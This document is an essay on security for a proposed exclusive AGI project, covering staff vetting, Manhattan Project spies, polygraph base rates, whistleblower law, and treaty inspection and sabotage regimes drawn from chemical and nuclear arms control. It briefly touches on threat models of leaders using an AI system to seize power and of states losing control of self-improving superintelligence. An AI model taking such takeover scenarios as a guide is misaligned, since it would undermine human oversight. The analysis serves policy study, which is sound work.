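Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's scientists to undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", work in separate compartments, and face prison for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. The scientists would also sign non-compete clauses barring them from similar AI projects after they left. California, where most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters, enforces almost no such clauses, so a project there would need a federal law to override the state's. If the monopoly worked, the clause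 would add little inside member states, because nobody else could lawfully do the work. It would matter most when a scientist got an offer from a state outside the treaty, whose courts could ignore it.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting for private laboratories. Staff at the lowest level would pass baseline checks and sign an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, while those at the highest would face interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions on later work. The draft says the highest level is the closest a private organisation could come to a government clearance, but leaves open whether it would be good enough. A company can't search intelligence files to find out whether one of an applicant's references works for a foreign spy agency.

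### What AI companies do now

Current practice is looser. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that anyone who could access OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict access controls. It had also compartmentalized some work by 2025. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes "information tenting", under which only staff formally "read in" to a project could discuss it. The system frustrated some teams and slowed their work.

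The companies also train their staff to recognise spies. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI warns employees about strangers who befriend them at playgrounds or try to seduce them. It tells them not to wear the company's logo outside the office and to wipe their whiteboards in case spies have recruited the cleaners.

Two cases from 2026 suggest the threat is real. In January, a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets for China. In October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and accused him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors have charged him only under a recording statute, and his lawyer calls the allegations wholly out of character.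 According to a court filing, Alfozan had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Such tools make it more important to compartmentalize information, because an employee can find documents without knowing where they are kept.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help for the companies with vetting. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists better vetting among the field's priorities, but the industry, government and civil society leaders consulted for the paper did not rank it in the top ten.

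### The spies at Los Alamos

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. About 130,000 people worked on it at its peak, and most Americans learned of it only when the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. However, the Soviet Union had already known about it for years.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, wanted each person to know only what their job required. Thousands of workers at Oak Ridge enriched uranium without knowing what it was for. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb, persuaded Groves to let scientists there discuss one another's problems at a weekly colloquium, because he thought the design would otherwise take too long. As a result, the people who knew most about the bomb worked where information was least restricted. An AGI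 project would also have to choose between restricting information and letting researchers share ideas, especially if they needed to share ideas to make the system safe.

At least two of the physicists at Los Alamos were Soviet spies. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a German communist who had fled the Nazis and become a British subject. Britain's security service had reports about his politics but cleared him anyway, and the Americans relied on its assurances when he came to the United States with a British team in late 1943. By then he had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union for about two years. He confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

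Theodore Hall arrived at Los Alamos at 18, straight from Harvard. Within a year he had offered the Soviets what he knew about the bomb. American codebreakers later identified him from Soviet messages, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. The government never charged him, because it had little other evidence and did not want to reveal in court that it could read the messages.

Better vetting could have stopped Fuchs, because the warning was in his file. Hall was so young that investigators had little to examine. Neither man spied mainly for money, so checks on their debts would not have helped. Hall said decades later that he had feared what the United States might do with a monopoly on atomic weapons. An exclusive AGI project would give some of its staff the same reason to leak. A background check would miss that motive in anyone who acquired it on the job.

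The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium bomb. Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved, but one to two years is a common estimate. By that estimate, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without the spies instead of four.

### Why screening accuses so many innocent people

Polygraphs work badly for screening a whole staff, though employers will be tempted to use them that way because one spy can do so much damage. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review of the evidence for the US government, uses the example of testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The examiner can set the test to catch most of the spies or to spare most of the loyal staff, but not both.

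| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, the test catches 80 per cent of the spies and wrongly fails 16 per cent of the loyal employees. Because loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to one, the test produces about 200 false accusations for every spy caught, and an employee who fails has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy. If 1,000 of the 10,000 employees were spies, the same test would catch 800 of them and wrongly fail 1,440 loyal employees, so an employee who failed would have a 36 per cent chance of being a spy. With the second setting, far fewer people fail, but the test misses eight of the ten spies.

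A project with 5,000 technical staff and the same proportion of spies would catch four of its five spies but would also have to investigate 799 loyal employees. If it dismissed everyone who failed, it would lose about a sixth of its staff. Monitoring software also flags loyal employees, and it runs every day. If it wrongly flagged one employee in a thousand each day, investigators would have five new innocent suspects a day.

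The National Research Council's example assumes a more accurate test than the evidence supports, and a trained spy might know how to beat the test. The Council therefore advises agencies to treat a failed test, at most, as a reason to investigate further. It accepts that polygraphs may deter some spies and prompt some confessions, largely because people believe they work. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

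### Loyalty programmes and the Oppenheimer hearing

The United States had screened a much larger workforce in the early Cold War. In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all civilian federal employees. Investigators looked for disloyalty, which could include sympathy with any organisation on a list kept by the attorney general. The accused could ask for a hearing but often could not find out who had accused them. Dorothy Bailey, a training officer, lost her job on the word of anonymous informants, though she denied the charges under oath and no witness testified against her. An appeals court upheld her dismissal in 1950, and the Supreme Court split four to four, which let the dismissal stand.

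President Eisenhower replaced the programme in 1953 with a broader test, under which agencies could keep only employees whose work was clearly consistent with national security. The order listed "sexual perversion" as a concern, and agencies used it to dismiss thousands of gay employees. By one common estimate, the two programmes led to about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations between 1947 and 1956. Yet codebreakers and defectors, rather than loyalty boards, exposed the best-known spies.

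Oppenheimer's case shows how easily a government can use security rules against a critic. The government had some grounds for concern. In early 1943 a friend mentioned a way of passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to tell security officers and then gave them a partly false story. Groves knew this but kept him on, and the Atomic Energy Commission renewed his clearance in 1947. In 1949 he chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

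The Atomic Energy Commission suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. The next spring, a three-member board found that he was loyal and had been discreet with secrets. It still recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners agreed by four votes to one, citing his character and associations. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the documents that the board had read. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She found that the commission had broken its own rules and that the process had been biased and unfair.

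An AGI project could reduce this danger by judging staff on what they do, such as copying files or hiding foreign contacts, instead of on their opinions about the project. That would not have fully protected Oppenheimer, because he had lied to a security officer, and officials who want to remove a critic can usually find some old lapse. He would have had a better chance with access to all the evidence and an appeal to someone outside the commission. The safest controls for dissenters are those that apply equally to everyone, such as a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights.

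### What a citizenship rule would cost

Excluding foreigners looks like a simpler way to keep out spies. Mint reports that several Trump administration officials have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says that in 2026 officials considered barring all foreign employees from frontier models, until companies objected.

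American AI depends heavily on immigrants. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a finding by the think tank MacroPolo that 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72 per cent now work at American institutions.

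These figures overstate the effect of a citizenship rule, because many immigrants have become citizens and some Americans studied abroad. Companies do not publish their own numbers. But if 70 per cent of a 5,000-person technical staff came from abroad and half of those had become citizens, the rule would still exclude 1,750 people.

The rule would also have worked poorly at Los Alamos, where it would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall. It would have deprived the wider project of Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

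Excluded researchers can also take their skills to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The US government kept him in the country for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led its missile program. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that a research grant applicant whom the government rejects on security grounds still has the idea and has more reason to look for foreign money. An exclusive project would make the problem worse, because the people it turned away could not lawfully continue their work in any member state.

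Just Security recommends matching the checks to the harm each employee could do. Most staff would need only an immigration check and a search of government watch lists. Those who work with unreleased models would also have to explain their foreign travel, contacts and business ties, and the few who could move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny. Some Chinese nationals would still need export licences, and laboratories might have to keep them out of tests designed to produce weapons information.

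California law hinders even these checks. When an employer hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant, the applicant can ask for a copy of the report. Security specialists complain that this could reveal a counterintelligence assessment to a spy, and Just Security suggests that Congress override the rule for sensitive AI jobs. But the rule also lets a loyal applicant correct a mistake, which Dorothy Bailey could hardly do without knowing who had accused her.

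A multinational project could not apply a citizenship rule. It would probably have to rely on each member state to vet its own nationals, as the United States relied on Britain to vet Fuchs.

### Whistleblowers and the object of loyalty

The rules that stop employees from helping a rival can also stop them from reporting wrongdoing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 warning that China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members after a hacker got into the company's internal messages. OpenAI fired him in 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said the memo was part of the reason, which the company denied. Until May 2024, OpenAI also had exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company.

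Employees of AI companies have since gained some legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. The act does not protect someone who goes to the press. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would cover AI workers nationwide.

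Staff with security clearances have fewer protected ways to report concerns. Intelligence employees and contractors can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and, through that office, to the congressional intelligence committees. Federal law forbids agencies to retaliate, including by revoking a clearance, but employees must seek a remedy mainly within the executive branch. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally refused to review the merits of clearance decisions. An employee who gives classified evidence to a journalist risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. If a government took over a private laboratory and classified its work, the staff would probably lose much of their protection under California law.

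Open Casebook, a collection of law course materials, describes recent cases in which the executive branch revoked security clearances to punish lawyers, civil servants and appointees. It suggests that courts may be willing to intervene when the government retaliates against lawful activity or political speech. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked the revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Zaid could keep practising law while he sued, but an AI researcher who lost a clearance under a monopoly would have no other laboratory to join.

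A project that selects its staff for loyalty also has to decide what they should be loyal to. American officials swear an oath to the Constitution, which at least gives them grounds to refuse an unlawful order. If the project's leaders instead chose people for loyalty to themselves, they would screen out the employees most likely to object to using the system to seize power, even before automation reduced the number of people needed to do it.

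In a multinational project, whether a leak counted as whistleblowing would depend partly on the employee's nationality. Suppose a Brazilian engineer at MAGIC discovered that the United States and China were secretly using its models against other members. If she told her own government, Brazil would regard her as a whistleblower, but she could go to prison under MAGIC's secrecy rules.

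## Inspecting states that do not consent

A government can force its own companies to admit inspectors, but it has no such authority over other states. A monopoly that reached abroad would need foreign governments to open their data centres, and perhaps their military bases. Governments have sometimes opened such places in exchange for the same access to a rival's. Inspectors have found it much harder to get in without that exchange.

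### Inspections as part of a bargain

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could inspect the other's declared sites at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year, and station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The START treaty, signed that year, set up similar inspections for long-range nuclear weapons.

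Each side put up with foreign inspectors because it could send its own, but either could stop cooperating. Inspections under New START, the last treaty in the series, ended during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Even states that consent to inspection limit what inspectors can see. During the INF talks, the United States proposed a right to inspect any suspected site in either country. When the Soviets seemed ready to agree, American military and intelligence officials began to worry about exposing their own secrets, and the United States dropped the idea.

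An exclusive AGI project would have less to offer. The states it inspected would have to give up frontier AI while the inspectors' governments kept building it. Those states might accept a share of the benefits in return, but if they didn't, the project would have to impose the inspections on them.

### What the UN could demand of Iraq

The fullest example of imposed inspection is the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998. Jean Pascal Zanders, an arms-control researcher, writes that most inspection systems begin by assuming that states comply, and that UNSCOM's approach was new.

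After Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire in April 1991. Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and it had to give them up. UNSCOM would oversee this work, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq accepted within three days. It had little choice, because the Council would keep trade sanctions in place until it disarmed.

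According to the UN's description of UNSCOM, inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy records, interview officials, take samples and photograph from the air. UNSCOM carried out more than 250 missions. It cost up to $30 million a year, which Iraq ultimately had to pay. Other governments lent aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much.

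### Seven years of inspections

Iraq's first declaration listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles, and denied that it had a biological weapons programme. In June 1991, according to a UN chronology, Iraqi guards fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September, inspectors found papers about the nuclear weapons programme and refused to hand them back. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

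In March 1992 Iraq admitted to another 89 missiles and more chemical weapons. It had secretly destroyed most of them the previous summer, although the ceasefire terms required international supervision. In July 1992 it kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. When they got in, the evidence suggested that someone had removed material in the meantime.

Despite all this, UNSCOM disposed of most of what it was looking for. It destroyed or supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, along with large quantities of chemical agents and the equipment to make them.

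The biological programme took much longer to uncover, even though UNSCOM had almost unlimited legal access. In July 1995, after four years of that access, UNSCOM had collected overwhelming evidence, and Iraq conceded that it had run an offensive programme but denied having put any agents into weapons. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. His defection led Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons and to hand over a large archive, which it claimed Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm.

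Iraq continued to obstruct the inspectors. In March 1996 it delayed entry to five sites for up to 17 hours, which the Security Council called a clear violation. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside another site filmed Iraqis burning documents and dumping the ashes in a river. Iraq then demanded that American inspectors leave and declared eight presidential sites off limits. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise in February 1998, and inspectors entered all eight sites that spring under special procedures.

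### Spying and the 1998 bombing

The compromise broke down in October 1998, when Iraq ended its cooperation with UNSCOM. Iraq backed down in November under threat of air strikes, but a month later UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. The inspectors left, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days from 16 December in Operation Desert Fox. UNSCOM's inspectors never went back, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, so the strikes that punished Iraq for obstructing inspections also ended UNSCOM's work there.

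Within weeks, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover. UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials, because it wanted to know how they were hiding weapons. But the *Washington Post* reported that American agencies had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's gear without telling its leaders, and used it to listen to the Iraqi military. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, often as an excuse to keep them out, and the reports showed that the accusation was partly true.

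UNSCOM was vulnerable because it depended on governments for staff, aircraft and information. Any inspectorate searching for hidden AI chips would have the same problem. It would need tips from intelligence agencies, which would want to know what the inspectors saw.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which employed its own staff. France, Russia and China abstained, according to the Washington Institute, and Iraq refused to let the new inspectors in until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

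UNMOVIC inspected about 400 sites in less than four months. Its head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in early March 2003 that Iraq was cooperating more, though late and under pressure. His teams had found a few empty chemical munitions but no stockpile. They were also supervising the destruction of Al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly slightly further than 150 kilometres. Blix still had questions about anthrax and the nerve agent VX, and said answering them would take months. The IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

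After the invasion, Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, led the American search for weapons. The searchers found only old munitions. Duelfer's 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had resumed production.

### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

Iraq's own secrecy caused much of the problem. Since no inspector had watched Iraq destroy the weapons in 1991, UNSCOM could only compare incomplete records with buried fragments. Iraq had also lied so often that inspectors had good reason to doubt it even when it told the truth. Saddam Hussein may not have wanted to remove all doubt, because he feared Iran, as he later told his American interrogators.

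But even an honest government would struggle to convince a suspicious inspector. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a state has hidden weapons, and that one search would find them half the time. After a search that finds nothing, the inspector should still put the chance at 82 per cent, and after three such searches at 53 per cent. An inspector who started at 10 per cent would be down to about 1 per cent after the same three searches. These figures assume that the searches are independent, but a good hiding place would defeat all three, so empty searches should reassure the inspector even less.

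Syria shows that the suspicion can be justified. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, a year and a half after President Assad fell. Nineteen questions about the original declaration remain open. Syria declared 26 sites, but the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved.

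The MIRI draft would require inspectors to certify the destruction of every chip. This would prevent a repeat of Iraq's secret destruction of weapons, but only for chips the inspectors already knew about. If records of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips were wrong by 1 per cent, about 200,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Some would be broken and others miscounted, but the inspectors could not tell these from hidden ones. A government would find it even harder to prove that it had kept no copy of a stolen model.

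### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a way to investigate one another without a war. Any of them can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, and joining the treaty means agreeing to this in advance. The Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* and related rules set out the steps:

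1. **Request.** The accuser names the site, the suspected violation and the grounds for suspicion. The Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* urges states to talk first, but does not require it.
2. **Vote.** The treaty's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that this takes a three-quarters majority, which means 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
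3. **Notice.** The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. No inspector can be a national of either state.
4. **Perimeter.** The accused state has 24 hours to accept the proposed boundary around the site or offer a wider one. It must take the inspectors there within 36 hours of their arrival. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours later, the accused state's boundary stands.
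5. **Exit checks.** The accused state must start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival. Once they reach the site, the inspectors can search outgoing vehicles, but not people or private cars.
6. **Managed access.** The inspectors must get inside the perimeter within 108 hours of arriving in the country. The accused state can still remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let the inspectors see only a random selection of buildings. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it conceals has nothing to do with the accusation.

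Including the 12 hours' notice, the accused state could have five days to remove evidence. This delay matters less for chemical weapons, which tend to leave traces in soil and on surfaces, than it would for an AI model, which someone could delete in minutes.

### Why nobody has used them

By late 2026 no state was publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. Part of the reason may be that the threat of one deterred some states from cheating, but it clearly didn't deter Assad, who kept undeclared weapons and used chemical weapons while Syria was a member of the treaty.

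Deterrence also cannot explain why states that accuse others of cheating don't ask for an inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran in the treaty's first years without requesting one. In October 2026, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* accused Russia of repeatedly using Novichok nerve agents. Britain asked the Council not to let such violations go unchallenged, but it has never requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest means of contesting them.

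Accusers have several reasons not to request an inspection. They may have to reveal how they obtained their evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence, even if it moved the weapons the day before. The suspect can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own military sites. Because nobody has used the procedure, the first request would look like an unusually hostile act. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged states to set a precedent.

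States also have gentler options. The director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, can send a fact-finding mission after serious allegations of use (International Peace Institute, 2017). Such missions went to Syria, including after the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week after that attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. An inspection would have been less dangerous than air strikes and easier to defend legally, but it would probably not have uncovered the hidden munitions unless the accusers already knew where to look.

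### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA can demand a "special inspection" if a state's declarations are inconsistent with the evidence. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's samples suggested several operations, and therefore more plutonium. American satellite images showed two sites near the Yongbyon reactor that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which could have settled the question. In February 1993 Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked to inspect the sites.

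In 1993 North Korea refused to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites, saying they were military. In March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but still did not admit inspectors to the two sites. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed evidence of past plutonium production, and the United States considered bombing the complex.

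The two countries made a deal instead. North Korea froze the reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The agreement put off the disputed inspection for years. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and then left the treaty. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

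Scher and colleagues mention North Korea as a case where a government's intelligence led the IAEA to demand an inspection of two sites. But the IAEA never got into them, and a later bargain is what stopped plutonium production for eight years. Discovering a violation is of limited use if nobody is willing to force the suspect to let inspectors in or pay it to stop.

### The MIRI draft's inspection rules

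Article X of the MIRI draft adapts the chemical weapons procedure to AI. Any member could request an inspection if it had credible information about dangerous AI work. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve the inspection unanimously. In a different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a 15-member council decides by majority. That version is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers.

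| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues | Version on the book's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object | Every council member must agree | A majority of the council must agree |
| Latest time for access | 108 hours after inspectors enter the country | 24 hours after the council's call | 24 hours after the agency's call |
| Searches at the exits | Vehicles, except private cars | People and vehicles | People and vehicles |
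| Choice of inspectors | No nationals of either state | Accuser and accused must approve them | Accuser and accused must approve them |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each member state | 20 in each member state |

Both AI versions are much faster than the chemical weapons rules, but they allow more time than the 17-hour delays for which the Security Council condemned Iraq. The accused state might also gain time by objecting to inspectors, unless both sides had already agreed on a list of them.

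The limit of 20 inspections a year protects states from harassment, but with so few, inspectors would need very good tips. If a country had 1,000 suspicious buildings and one contained a hidden cluster, inspecting 20 at random would give a 2 per cent chance of finding it in a year. Council members could raise the limit only by consensus, so either founder could block an increase.

### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

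Inspectors could tell fairly quickly whether an undeclared building contained a forbidden cluster by counting the chips, looking at the cables between them and comparing serial numbers with the treaty's register. More than 16 H100s would be a violation whatever they had been used for. A cluster just above the limit might fit into three servers of about 130 kilograms each, which a few people could load into a van. Watching the exits would prevent this only if it began before the operators learned of the inspection.

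Finding out what a declared cluster had done last month would be much harder. The operator could delete the logs and the model within 24 hours and keep a copy elsewhere. Inspectors might still find gaps in the records or power use that didn't match them. As in Iraq, that could leave the inspectors with strong suspicions but no proof.

Military sites would be the hardest to inspect. A government might also use the computers there to design weapons or analyse intelligence, and would want something like managed access, which limits what inspectors can see. At a chemical plant, inspectors can still take samples around equipment they are not allowed to see. At a military data centre that had logged off its computers, inspectors could count the machines but learn little about what they had been used for. Under the version on the book's website, inspectors would treat clusters differently according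 to their sensitivity for national security. Many states would probably insist on that, but a cheating government could then hide its training run in one of the more sensitive clusters.

Inspectors could see model weights, training methods, customers' data and the building's security arrangements. They would also learn exactly where the power and cooling equipment was, which would help anyone planning to sabotage or bomb the building. Article X requires inspectors to protect sensitive information and report only what matters to the treaty. But the same article requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, including inspection results. If an Indian company's data centre came under suspicion, its secrets could therefore reach the two governments most able to use them against it.

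### When a council member is the suspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars the accused state from voting on its own inspection. Article X has no such rule. If China suspected a secret American training run, the United States could block the inspection by refusing its consent, and each founder could do the same to protect an ally.

The veto would matter most at undeclared sites, which challenge inspections are meant to reach, and less at declared ones, where American and Chinese inspectors would already be present. The United States and China would still have their intelligence agencies, and the draft explicitly lets both countries run their own verification. A government that remained suspicious would have to accept the uncertainty, leave the treaty or take "protective action", which could mean sabotage or an air strike. Attacking a suspected American or Chinese site would require fewer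 votes than inspecting it, because the draft would let a government take protective action without the council's prior approval.

Majority voting would remove the veto, but it might also keep out the most important members. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the treaty serves their security and economic interests. The United States might refuse an inspection it could not block. When Congress passed the law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it authorised the president to refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such right.

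A powerful member can also weaken inspectors by not paying its dues. The Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in October 2026 the OPCW was running out of money because members, particularly the United States, had not paid on time. Its director-general warned that it might have to cut back its work in Syria. Under the MIRI draft, only council members would fund the regular budget, so the budget would at first depend entirely on the two states with the most AI to inspect.

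Other countries would have less protection. India could ask the council to inspect an American site, but a single American vote would block the inspection. If the United States and China agreed to inspect an Indian military base, India would have 24 hours to let them in.

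## Sanctions, sabotage and military force against rival states

If a government refuses to admit inspectors, the enforcer has to accept the refusal, offer something in return for access or force the government to comply. Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty permits force, up to military strikes on data centres. Governments have used most of the same methods against other countries' nuclear programmes, with mixed results.

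### What Article XII would allow

A member that suspects another of cheating first asks it for an explanation. Article XI gives the suspect 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council then finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which are the last three steps in this table.

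| Step | Intended effect | Who else it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and economic sanctions | Cut off chips, equipment and money | Businesses and the general public |
| Asset restrictions and visa bans | Put pressure on the people in charge | Researchers with no part in the violation |
| Cyber operations | Spoil a training run or damage machines | Other customers of the same data centre |
| Seizure | Take the chips away | Owners who used theirs lawfully |
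| Military strikes | Destroy chips or the buildings that house them | Staff, neighbours and anyone sharing the power supply |

A state would need credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or was about to. Its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it would have to try milder measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. It could not annex territory or overthrow the government.

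These conditions are sensible, but the attacker would judge its own evidence. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, and the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. A developer's intent doesn't matter under the treaty, so evidence of a modest hidden cluster might be enough to justify an attack. Scher and colleagues reply that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, and that written rules make misuse less likely.

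Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met the conditions. States that never joined would have made no such promise, but Article XII would apply to them anyway. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Even after it left, the remaining members could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

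Article XII rests on the claim that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If an exclusive project that intended to build superintelligence used this argument against rivals, they could use it against the project too.

### Why sanctions may be too slow

In the standard survey of economic sanctions, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged 34 per cent of 204 episodes at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition, which covered 115 cases, and accepted only five. Threats may work better than these figures suggest. In a 2014 study, Nicholas Miller found that the threat of American sanctions had deterred states that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The states that ended up under sanctions were mostly those that had little to lose or were unusually determined.

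Sanctions helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which Iran gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and admitted more inspectors. The deal came more than eight years after the first UN sanctions, and the United States left it in 2018. A large AI training run takes only months. Sanctions on chips could make the next run smaller, but an enforcer that wanted to stop a run already under way would have to consider sabotage.

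### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. A state that expected to be dominated, or feared that its rival would lose control of the system, would sabotage the project. It might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every government expected such sabotage, none would try to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

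This scheme would threaten an exclusive national project as much as protect it. The United States could sabotage a Chinese rival to its own project, but China would have the same reason to sabotage the American one. Hendrycks and Khoja write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that even a country's allies would have cause for grave concern if that country let AI systems design their own successors. They also advise against protecting projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation. An exclusive project could hardly follow that advice, since it would need strong security to prevent theft of its model weights.

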